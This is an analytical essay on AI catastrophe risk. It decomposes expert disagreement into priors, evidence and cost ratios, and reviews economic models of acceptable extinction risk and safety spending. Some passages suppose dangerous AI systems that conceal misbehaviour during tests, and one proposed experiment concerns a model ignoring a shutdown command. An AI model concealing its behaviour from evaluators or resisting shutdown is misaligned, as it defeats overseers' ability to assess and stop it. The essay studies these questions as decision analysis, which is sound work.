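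$$\delta\, v(c) < g, \quad\text{that is,}\quad v(c) < \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, people should continue until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

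How soon people should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

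Jones made up the 1% annual risk, and the answer is very sensitive to it. At 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so people should never start using the AI.

His other model avoids this problem by asking what one-off risk would be acceptable. Let U₀ be the value of the future without AI and U₁ its value with safe AI. An AI catastrophe leaves nothing. Going ahead is then better as long as the risk is below

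$$\delta^* = 1-\frac{U_0}{U_1}$$

This cut-off is a danger threshold, so we can turn it into a cost ratio:

$$R=\frac{U_0}{U_1-U_0}$$

The numerator is what a catastrophe would destroy, and the denominator is what people would miss by needlessly giving up AI.

Suppose γ is 2, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% with it, and 1% of people die each year either way. On Jones's assumptions, the future without AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption per person, and the future with AI is worth 342 years. The acceptable risk is therefore 4.9%. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the future would be worth only 350 years, because of the ceiling on well-being. But if AI halved the death rate as well as raising growth to 10%, the future would be worth 458 years, and the acceptable risk would rise to 29%.

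| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The sceptics' 0.12% is below every figure in the table. The concerned group's 20% is too high if γ is 2 or 3 and AI brings only wealth, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. For someone in the middle of the concerned group, whether the risk is acceptable could therefore depend on how much they expect AI to improve medicine.

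Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much stricter results from a similar choice. They assume 30% growth with AI and discount future well-being by 3% a year. The acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then 45% if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

Most of the difference from Jones comes from how they value life. They measure consumption against a bare minimum for survival, and their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption if γ is 1.5, and 47,000 if γ is 2. Using Jones's value of 6 years instead would raise their cut-offs for acceptable risk to about 16% and 8%, respectively. Governments value life at close to Jones's figure, which is a reason to doubt the very low cut-offs.

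### Paying to make AI safer

People can also spend money to make AI safer, which reduces the risk without giving up the technology. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and works out how much to spend on safety.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). How much to spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that a 1% risk of extinction will arrive in ten years, that safety work can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part. People should keep spending on safety until another dollar would be worth as much to them spent on consumption.

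On these assumptions, they should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

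These figures count only people alive today. If we include one future generation as large as the present population, the 15.8% becomes 29.5%. If the risk over the decade were only 0.12%, Jones's formula would give zero spending when only living people count, and about 7% of output when the future generation counts too. Two sceptics with the same forecast could therefore disagree about whether to spend anything, because only one of them counts future people.

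### If only people alive today count

Nick Bostrom helped make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that high risks may be worth taking for the sake of people who would otherwise die of old age. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day.

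His simplest calculation uses life expectancy. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

Building superintelligence would raise people's life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe were below about 97%. A catastrophe would take 40 years of life from each person, only about 3% of the 1,360 years each would miss if superintelligence were never built. The threshold is this high because superintelligence is assumed to make lives very long. If it added just 20 years, the acceptable risk would be 33%.

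Waiting may be better than launching at once, because safety research could reduce the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and research reduces the initial risk p₀ at a rate r. The best time to wait is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Starting from the concerned group's 20%, the best wait is about eight months if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 15 months if it cuts the risk by 90% a year. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile. The longest wait at any rate of progress is about 3.3 years. Starting from the sceptics' 0.12%, the best choice is to launch immediately unless research could remove almost all the risk within months. On this valuation, the huge gap between the two groups' probabilities becomes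 a disagreement about a few years' delay.

Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, which suggests that they value extra years less the more they already have. When Bostrom allows for this, longer waits become worthwhile. He also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment.

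The table shows what each group's final median would imply under different valuations, if the choice were simply to go ahead or not.

| Valuation | Acceptable risk | Cost ratio | Sceptical (0.12%) | Concerned (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400-year lives | 97% | 0.03 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Jones, γ = 2, half the death rate | 29% | 2.4 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Jones, γ = 2, growth only | 4.9% | 19.5 | Go ahead | Restrict |
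| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 356 | Go ahead | Restrict |
| Growiec and Prettner, γ = 2 | 0.001% | 87,000 | Restrict | Restrict |

The largest cost ratio is about three million times the smallest, while the concerned group's odds of catastrophe are only about 200 times the sceptics'. Differences in how people weigh harms and lost benefits could therefore matter far more than differences in probability. But the cost ratios come from a few researchers trying out assumptions, so they aren't evidence of what the 22 participants believed. The comparison is also rough, because the models concern immediate extinction after a single decision, while the participants estimated the risk of catastrophe over the rest of the century.

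### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out everyone who might be born later. In an online discussion of the paper, he told a critic that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view. The critic expected people to quote the paper as support for going faster. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as largely a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

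Counting future people can reverse the result. Suppose each of them would live 80 years with or without superintelligence, and extinction would prevent them from existing. If we count their years the same as those of people alive today, about 70 future people for every living person would raise Bostrom's cost ratio from 0.03 to 4, enough for someone who puts the risk at 20% to favour restriction. Someone who puts it at 0.12% would need about 14,000 future people for every living person. Humanity could last long enough to reach that number.

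Population ethicists have long disagreed about whether the loss of future people makes extinction worse. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues instead that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. If that is right, future generations probably give us an extra reason to prevent extinction.

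The opposite worry is that the interests of future people could outweigh those of everyone alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley discuss the longtermist argument that the distant future matters so much morally that we should reduce existential risk even if it requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They don't think democratic governments can base policy on this argument, but they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

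Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too.

That last result assumes that people must adopt AI now or never. If they could build a safer version later, most future generations would still get the longer lives and would lose very little from a short delay. Someone who cares about the distant future can therefore support a long pause and still strongly oppose a permanent ban.

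Another question is whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to 10% of the population dying, since each person faces a 10% chance of death in both cases, though he acknowledges that many people's instincts differ. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason to treat the cases differently, which is that people can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but extinction removes that possibility. Treating extinction as worse would raise the cost ratio.

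### Can people get the benefits later?

A pause harms living people more than it harms future generations, because some of the living will die before it ends. Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which gives the correct average of 40 remaining years of life. But about 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short pause.

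If the risk is 20% and the potential gain is still a 1,400-year life, a one-year pause is worthwhile at a death rate of 2.5% a year only if it reduces the risk by about two percentage points, while at 0.8% a reduction of half a point is enough. These thresholds don't apply to long pauses, because death rates among today's population will rise as people age.

A pause might also never end. If superintelligence would have been safe, a one-year delay reduces life expectancy by about 10 years per person at current death rates, while a permanent ban reduces it by 1,360. Even a 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent therefore adds almost 14 years to the expected loss, more than the delay itself. Bostrom says this could happen if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks a permanent halt is less likely when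 a company pauses by using up its lead over competitors than under an international ban, since the company's pause ends when the others catch up.

Extinction is permanent too, and the chance to learn more before an irreversible step can favour going slowly. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that gradual adoption of a powerful technology may be best when its harms are uncertain and its adopters don't bear all of them. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to let people pause while safety improves, and finds with his corrected code that they sometimes should.

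If we value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest calculation falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of the promised 1,400 years are far in the future. Discounting the future this way can also be a reason to hurry. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person would want it to start soon.

### Who gains, who loses and who decides

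Individuals can differ greatly from the average. Bostrom points out that someone who is old, ill or poor has more to gain from an early launch than someone young, healthy and comfortable, who can wait for better odds. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch. Jones likewise expects poor people to accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them than to rich people.

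These are claims about people's interests, which may differ from what they want. Bostrom cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people value extra years, but it also suggests that many would be reluctant to risk the time they have left, even for a large improvement.

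The gains may also go to different people from those who bear the losses. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a household whose income AI would displace may reject AI development that benefits society as a whole if it can't buy a share of the gains. The government could tax the owners of AI to compensate the household. If growth were explosive, even a wasteful transfer might be large enough to change the household's mind. The cost ratio therefore depends partly on politics and on whether people trust the promise of compensation.

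The people who make the decision may weigh harms and lost benefits differently from those who live with the consequences. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide, and suspect that such people are unusually tolerant of existential risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

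Companies rarely explain how they decided how much risk to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had asked the public what risk was acceptable, or had used a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from other industries' standards.

### What surveys can tell us

Researchers usually survey people about harms and benefits separately, or about which will be larger. In an older US poll by Rethink Priorities, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. Yet far more people supported measures to slow some kinds of AI than opposed them. The poll doesn't show how much of the good people would give up for protection against the harm.

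A survey of people who are much more worried has the same gap. Kestin and Soares surveyed a self-selected audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 but didn't ask respondents to weigh the danger against the benefits. Of those surveyed, 96% agreed that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority.

A better question would fix the probabilities and specify the delay needed to lower the risk. For instance, researchers could ask people to choose between launching an AI that will cure most cancers but has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and waiting ten years for an equally useful AI with a 0.1% chance. Varying the delay and the risks would show roughly how long each person would wait for a given reduction in risk. Experts and the public could then answer the same question, so differences in their forecasts of AI progress wouldn't affect the result.

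### Same probability, different verdicts

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all think superintelligence has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, and they have to choose between building it and banning it permanently. People alive today have 40 years left on average. Ana and Ben expect safe superintelligence to add 60 years, but Chloe expects it to add only one, because she thinks ordinary medicine and simpler AI will soon provide most of the same treatments. Ben also counts 30 future people for every person alive, each of whom would live 80 years with or without superintelligence. (These figures are invented.)

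| | Years lost in a catastrophe | Years lost in a needless ban | Cost ratio | Danger threshold | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 60 | 0.67 | 60% | Build |
| Ben | 2,440 | 60 | 41 | 2.4% | Ban |
| Chloe | 40 | 1 | 40 | 2.4% | Ban |

The years in the table are per person alive today. Ben and Chloe have almost the same cost ratio, but for different reasons. Ana and Ben disagree about whether future people count, which is a question of values. Ana and Chloe have the same values but disagree about what superintelligence would do for medicine. Clinical results from simpler AI systems might help Ana and Chloe agree, but they would give Ana no reason to count future people.

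Ana's margin is −3.35 and Ben's is 0.76, and the whole gap of 4.11 comes from the costs of error. If a safety test they both trusted cut the probability of extinction below 2.4%, Ben would also want to build the AI system, without changing his mind about future generations.

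## Can the three parts really be told apart?

Ana, Ben and Chloe were easy to compare because each had a stated probability and cost ratio. Real people usually offer a verdict and some reasons, and there are serious objections to the idea that anyone can recover a prior, a likelihood ratio and a cost ratio from those. We could meet some of these objections by asking better questions, but others would remain because the split depends partly on how the analyst describes the problem.

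### Where does the prior end?

Suppose someone heard the argument for instrumental convergence in 2015, found it convincing, and has put the risk of catastrophe at 10% ever since. The argument could count as part of that person's prior, or as evidence that raised their estimate above a lower prior. Bayes' rule gives the same final probability either way.

Whether the analyst takes people's priors from before or after they hear an argument affects how we explain their disagreement. Suppose two people would both have put the danger at 1% before hearing the argument. One finds it convincing and multiplies the odds by 10, while the other thinks it worthless and leaves them unchanged. Both then see a test result and give it a likelihood ratio of 8. The whole gap between them, 2.30 in log-odds, comes from evidence if the analyst uses their priors from before the argument, and from priors if the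 analyst uses those from after it.

The 2023 study has this ambiguity too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments are useful for forecasting. An analyst could classify this as a difference in priors or in the reading of evidence, depending on how they define the two.

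Arguments are also an awkward kind of evidence, because they often contain no new facts. People had long known that humans wiped out many large mammals when someone first applied this fact to AI. A fact we already know has a probability of 1 whether or not AI is dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Yet people change their minds when old facts are put together in a new way. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and Jeffrey describes it in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* as one of "new explanation of common knowledge".

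One way around the problem is to treat the argument's existence as the evidence and ask how likely clever people would be to find such a good case for danger if there were no danger. Someone who thinks they would nearly always find one should give the argument a likelihood ratio close to 1, which is one way to explain the sceptics' distrust.

Moving the line between prior and evidence changes neither their sum nor the costs. In the earlier example of the pessimist and the optimist, costs account for 41% of the gap wherever the line goes. To divide the other 59%, the analyst has to choose and state a date that separates prior from evidence. The best date is probably today, with questions about results nobody has seen yet, because it is hard to work out what you would think if you didn't know something you have known for years.

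### A prior inside the likelihood ratio

Even when two people agree on the date and the test result, a difference in their likelihood ratios may really be a difference in priors. Suppose a dangerous system either misbehaves openly, in which case it fails a test 90% of the time, or conceals its behaviour, in which case it fails 10% of the time. A safe system also fails 10% of the time. One person thinks open misbehaviour makes up 80% of dangerous cases and another thinks it makes up 20%. Their likelihood ratios for a failed test are

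$$\frac{0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1}{0.1}=7.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}{0.1}=2.6$$

They agree completely about how the test works, but they have disagreed since before anyone ran it about which kinds of dangerous system are common.

"Dangerous" is a composite hypothesis here, which means it covers several possibilities that predict different results. Etz (2015) explains that the ratio for a composite hypothesis, called a Bayes factor, is an average of likelihood ratios weighted by the prior. The likelihood ratios here are 9 for open misbehaviour and 1 for concealment, and the two people weight them differently.

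Suppose both put the probability of danger at 10% before the test.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for open misbehaviour | 8% | 2% |
| Prior for concealment | 2% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failed test | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Probability of danger after a failed test | 45% | 22% |

Two analysts can trace the same disagreement between two people to different sources without either making a mistake. One asks only about "danger", finds that the two people have identical priors, and attributes the whole disagreement to how they read the evidence. The other asks about the two kinds of danger separately, finds that the two people read the evidence identically, and attributes the disagreement to their priors.

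More tests can show which description is more useful. Assuming that failures are independent within each kind of system, a second failure has a likelihood ratio of 8.8 for the first person and 6.5 for the second, because the first failure has already made open misbehaviour more likely. The gap between the two people in log-odds is 1.05 after one failure and 1.34 after two. It can never exceed 1.39, the logarithm of 4, because the first person's prior for open misbehaviour is four times the second's. If they disagreed instead about how often each kind of system fails, the gap could keep growing with every failure.

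The same harmful response could make one person more worried about a model and another less worried, because of a hidden assumption about how often dangerous models misbehave. Kaur calculates how one harmful response in 520 prompts should change the odds that a model is dangerous, if an acceptable model misbehaves half as often as a dangerous one. If dangerous models misbehave once in 1,000 prompts, the response raises the odds of danger by about 54%. If they misbehave once in 100, a dangerous model should give about five harmful responses, so seeing only one cuts the odds by a factor of nearly seven.

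The remedy is to list the kinds of danger before asking how probable the evidence is under each. Someone could always subdivide the list further, since a system might hide from some tests and not others, but it makes sense to stop once both people give the same probabilities of failure for every kind on the list. Any remaining disagreement is then about priors. If no list gets them to agree on those probabilities, they read the evidence differently.

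### One record of decisions, two explanations

We can't tell from someone's verdict whether they think harm is unlikely or don't much mind it. Suppose Marta puts the danger of a model at 10% and has a cost ratio of 10, while Neil puts it at 1.1% and has a cost ratio of 100. Marta's prior odds are ten times Neil's and her cost ratio is a tenth of his, so they will reach the same verdict on this model after any test result they read the same way.

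In general, we can multiply the prior odds by any number k and divide the cost ratio by k without changing the margin:

$$\ln(k\times\text{prior odds})+\ln(\text{likelihood ratio})+\ln\frac{\text{cost ratio}}{k}=\text{margin}$$

A company that follows Kaur's rule and demands little evidence before releasing a model may therefore be confident in its models or careless about harm. A regulator who studied all the company's release decisions could not tell which, unless the company had also disclosed one of the two figures.

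Economists call this difficulty the problem of state-dependent utility. They often infer beliefs from which bets people accept, but that choice also depends on how much the winnings would be worth to them in each outcome. Tsakas (2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her in one outcome than in the other, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal how likely she thinks it is.

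Suppose money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered. If she thought the chance of recovery was 50%, she would accept the same small bets as someone who thought it was 67% and valued money equally either way. Tsakas points out that such choices identify beliefs only if we assume that the outcome doesn't affect what money is worth.

Bets on human extinction are the extreme case, because the winner would not be alive to spend the money. Someone who thinks extinction is 25% likely has no more reason to bet on it than someone who thinks it is 0.1% likely.

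In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) argues that the standard axioms of expected utility do not provide a satisfactory basis for measuring probability from behaviour. In another paper, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond the choices people actually face. The problem may be more serious for some theories of belief than for others, and Baccelli has also argued that it can be solved even when people cannot influence the outcome.

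For disagreements about AI, hypothetical questions get around much of the problem. If we tell Marta and Neil to assume that the danger is 5%, Marta will release the model, because her danger threshold is 9.1%, and Neil will hold it back, because his is 1%. Their answers reveal a difference that a long record of their real choices couldn't. This method works only if people accept the stated figure. Someone who is privately sure that the danger is 30% may answer on that basis, and will then seem to have a higher cost ratio than they do.

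### Do values get into the probabilities?

So far we have assumed that a person's probabilities don't depend on their values. An old argument in the philosophy of science casts doubt on this. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasons as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
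4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgments.

We want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability Manhattan Project scientists had required before they ruled out an uncontrollable chain reaction and set off the first atomic bomb.

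The argument is harmless up to this point, because the fourth step describes the danger threshold in words. An obvious objection is that scientists could report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner's answer is more troubling, because he says that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which requires another value judgment. If Rudner is right, a forecaster who says 5% instead of 2% may already have considered what would happen if 2% turned out to be too low.

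Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first step. A batch of polio vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and a level of confidence in its safety that is high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children. A scientist can serve both the doctor and the vet by giving them the same probability and letting each apply their own values, but can't serve both by simply accepting the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe. Jeffrey responds to Rudner's answer by saying that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they need to accept other hypotheses.

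Jeffrey admitted that this view has great, possibly fatal, difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and it doesn't look much like actual science, since physics textbooks state their laws without attaching probabilities. These are smaller problems for a forecasting study, whose participants give probabilities without accepting any hypothesis. Someone can be fairly confident without first accepting a claim about how confident they are, just as they can be cold without working out the temperature.

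A later version of the argument is harder to answer because it concerns what happens before anyone assigns a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) discusses a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers. Pathologists have since re-examined the same slides twice.

| Reading of the slides | Undosed rats with liver tumours | Middle dose | Highest dose |
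|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, original study | 9 of 86 | 20 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency | 16 of 86 | 27 of 50 | 33 of 47 |
| 1990, for the paper industry | 2 of 86 | 9 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in undosed rats, but their counts differed. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the slides and took majority votes.

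Douglas argues that a pathologist judging borderline slides has to risk either calling too many growths cancerous, which leads to needless regulation, or calling too few, which harms public health, and that choosing between these risks requires a value judgment. Hiding which rats received which dose would only partly help here, because livers from rats given the two higher doses showed signs of poisoning that a pathologist would recognise.

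People who grade AI tests face borderline cases too. Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines what counts as harm, so a stricter judge finds a higher rate of harm in the same model. A grader who fears missing a dangerous model may therefore count every doubtful answer as misbehaviour. If that grader also applies a high cost ratio, they count the same worry twice.

We can avoid counting the costs of error twice by measuring how each grader treats models already known to be dangerous or safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict grader flags 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, while a lenient grader flags 60% and 5%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 3 for the strict grader and 12 for the lenient one. Values influenced where each grader drew the line, but anyone who knows these rates can still interpret the flag correctly. The method is less useful for evidence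 such as a historical analogy, because nobody has a set of known cases to test it on.

Values can also distort beliefs through motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusions that suit them. The Forecasting Research Institute raised this as one possible reason why its participants converged so little, but didn't test it. Political psychologists have tried to measure something similar. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) describes two studies, with 6,181 participants in the United States, that tested rival hypotheses about how political ideology relates to rigid beliefs. The studies measured rigidity by how little people updated their beliefs in line with the evidence. Doing the same for AI would require evidence whose correct weight we know, and the big arguments about catastrophe don't provide it.

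If motivated reasoning is common, dividing a disagreement into three parts will still describe it accurately but may not help much to resolve it. Suppose an investor gives AI catastrophe a low probability because a high one would be bad for business. We would classify this as a difference in priors, but test results would be unlikely to remove it.

### Two people, two catastrophes

Sometimes people who seem to disagree about a probability are thinking of different events. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, wrote that his probabilities were similar to the concerned group's, except that he considered human extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. He also found it unclear what would count in the question about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. For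 example, people might choose to follow AI advisers that really did act in their interests.

Suppose two people agree on everything. They both see a 20% chance that humans lose control of AI, including a 4% chance that humans also go extinct. They consider extinction 1,000 times as bad as a needless restriction, and a loss of control that people survive 100 times as bad. One answers a survey with extinction in mind and the other with any loss of control.

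| What the person has in mind | Probability | Cost ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | 1,000 | 3.73 |
| Any loss of control | 20% | 280 | 4.25 |

The second cost ratio is an average over the two kinds of outcome, weighted by their probabilities. An analyst who didn't notice the difference in wording would report that these people disagree by 1.79 about probability and by 1.27 in the opposite direction about costs, even though they don't disagree about anything.

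A written definition prevents most of this confusion. The 2023 study had one, so different definitions can't explain most of the gap between its two groups. Confusion is more likely in interviews and essays, where people often don't say which catastrophe they mean. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of an AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

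### People without a single probability

Some people decline to give a probability of catastrophe. Others give one but would struggle to say what it is based on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single number mixes up randomness and ignorance, and that most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance.

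Imagine a die on which you have seen only three of the six sides. One has a star and two are blank, so at least one side of the die has a star and at most four do. If you judge only from the sides you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

Lohn calls the first figure belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for something, and the second plausibility, meaning what is left after subtracting the evidence against it. An expert's view of catastrophe then consists of three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). From these we get

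$$\text{belief}=C,\qquad \text{plausibility}=1-N=C+I,\qquad \text{probability}=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Very different states of mind can produce the same probability. Someone with no ignorance who sets C at 0.25 arrives at a probability of 25%, and so does someone who sets C at 0.001 and N at 0.003 and assigns the remaining 0.996 to ignorance.

Lohn uses the starting medians from the 2023 study to show that two people can even have the same belief and very different probabilities.

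| | Belief | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

If the two groups thought this way, they would agree about the strength of the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't suggest that they thought this way, and they started from different reference classes, which suggests that their beliefs differed too. Nobody asked the questions that would settle this.

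The method has problems of its own. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32% and its plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remainder to safety, one standard combination rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%. Another rule, which treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that combination rules can have strange results. He also says that people may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which analysts have had more practice using.

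Belief and plausibility may not be enough to reach a verdict. Suppose two people both assign 1% belief to danger, 49% to safety and 50% to ignorance, and both have a cost ratio of 20, which puts their danger threshold at 4.8%. If one acts on belief (1%) and the other on plausibility (51%), the first will release the model and the second will hold it back, although they agree on all the numbers. They differ in their attitude to ignorance, which is a fourth source of disagreement that the margin leaves out.

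Statisticians have long argued about that attitude. Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. With two options, this means restricting AI whenever the cost ratio is above 1, however unlikely the danger is. Jeffrey objected that the rule treats nature as an opponent who knows what we dislike. But he also thought extreme caution is sometimes right, and said we lack an account of when it is right.

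Probabilities are still useful despite these complications. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for them, and also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. If someone's belief and plausibility are on the same side of the danger threshold, their attitude to ignorance doesn't affect the verdict. If they are on opposite sides, the analyst should report a range rather than force the person to choose one number.

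### A study that could separate the parts

Most of these difficulties come from missing questions, so a study could be designed to avoid them. The easiest way to start would be to recruit people who disagree about whether a laboratory should release one particular AI model that it has already tested.

1. **One hypothesis.** Everyone judges the same written claim, for example that releasing the model would cause at least 50 deaths within a year. They also agree on a list of ways in which this could happen, such as open misbehaviour and concealment, and give a prior for each.
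2. **A fixed list of evidence.** The researchers choose a set of test results that participants haven't seen, so that nobody's prior already includes them.
3. **Both conditional probabilities.** For each result, participants say how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false, given the results earlier on the list. They do this for each kind of danger separately.
4. **Choices at stated probabilities.** The researchers ask whether a participant would delay the release by a year if the chance of those deaths were 10%, then 5%, then 1%, and so on. The point at which the answer changes is the danger threshold. Someone who switches at 2% has a cost ratio of 49.
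5. **A check.** Participants see the results, then give a new probability and a verdict.

Laboratories could already supply some of these numbers. Kaur proposes a reporting template in which they would state the prior odds and the cost ratio behind their standard of evidence, along with a test's success rates against dangerous and acceptable models. If laboratories published the prior odds and the cost ratio separately, readers could tell Marta and Neil apart.

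The last step tests whether the three parts are enough. Suppose a participant has a prior of 2% that a model is dangerous and would delay its release if that probability reached 5%. They think a particular result has a 60% chance of appearing if the model is dangerous and a 20% chance if it isn't. After seeing that result, they should put the probability of danger at 5.8% and want to delay the release. If they say 3% instead, they didn't weigh the result as they had predicted. If they say 5.8% and still want to release the model, something else is affecting the verdict, perhaps their attitude to ignorance or a doubt about whether a delay would help.

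An experiment could also test whether people's values affect their probability estimates. All participants would read the same test report and estimate the chance that a model will ignore a command to shut down. Half would be told that ignoring the command would corrupt a shop's stock records, and the other half that it would cut off power to a hospital. The report would make clear that the model behaves identically in both settings, so the two groups should give the same estimates on average. If the hospital group's estimates are higher, the difference measures how much the stakes influenced what people believe.
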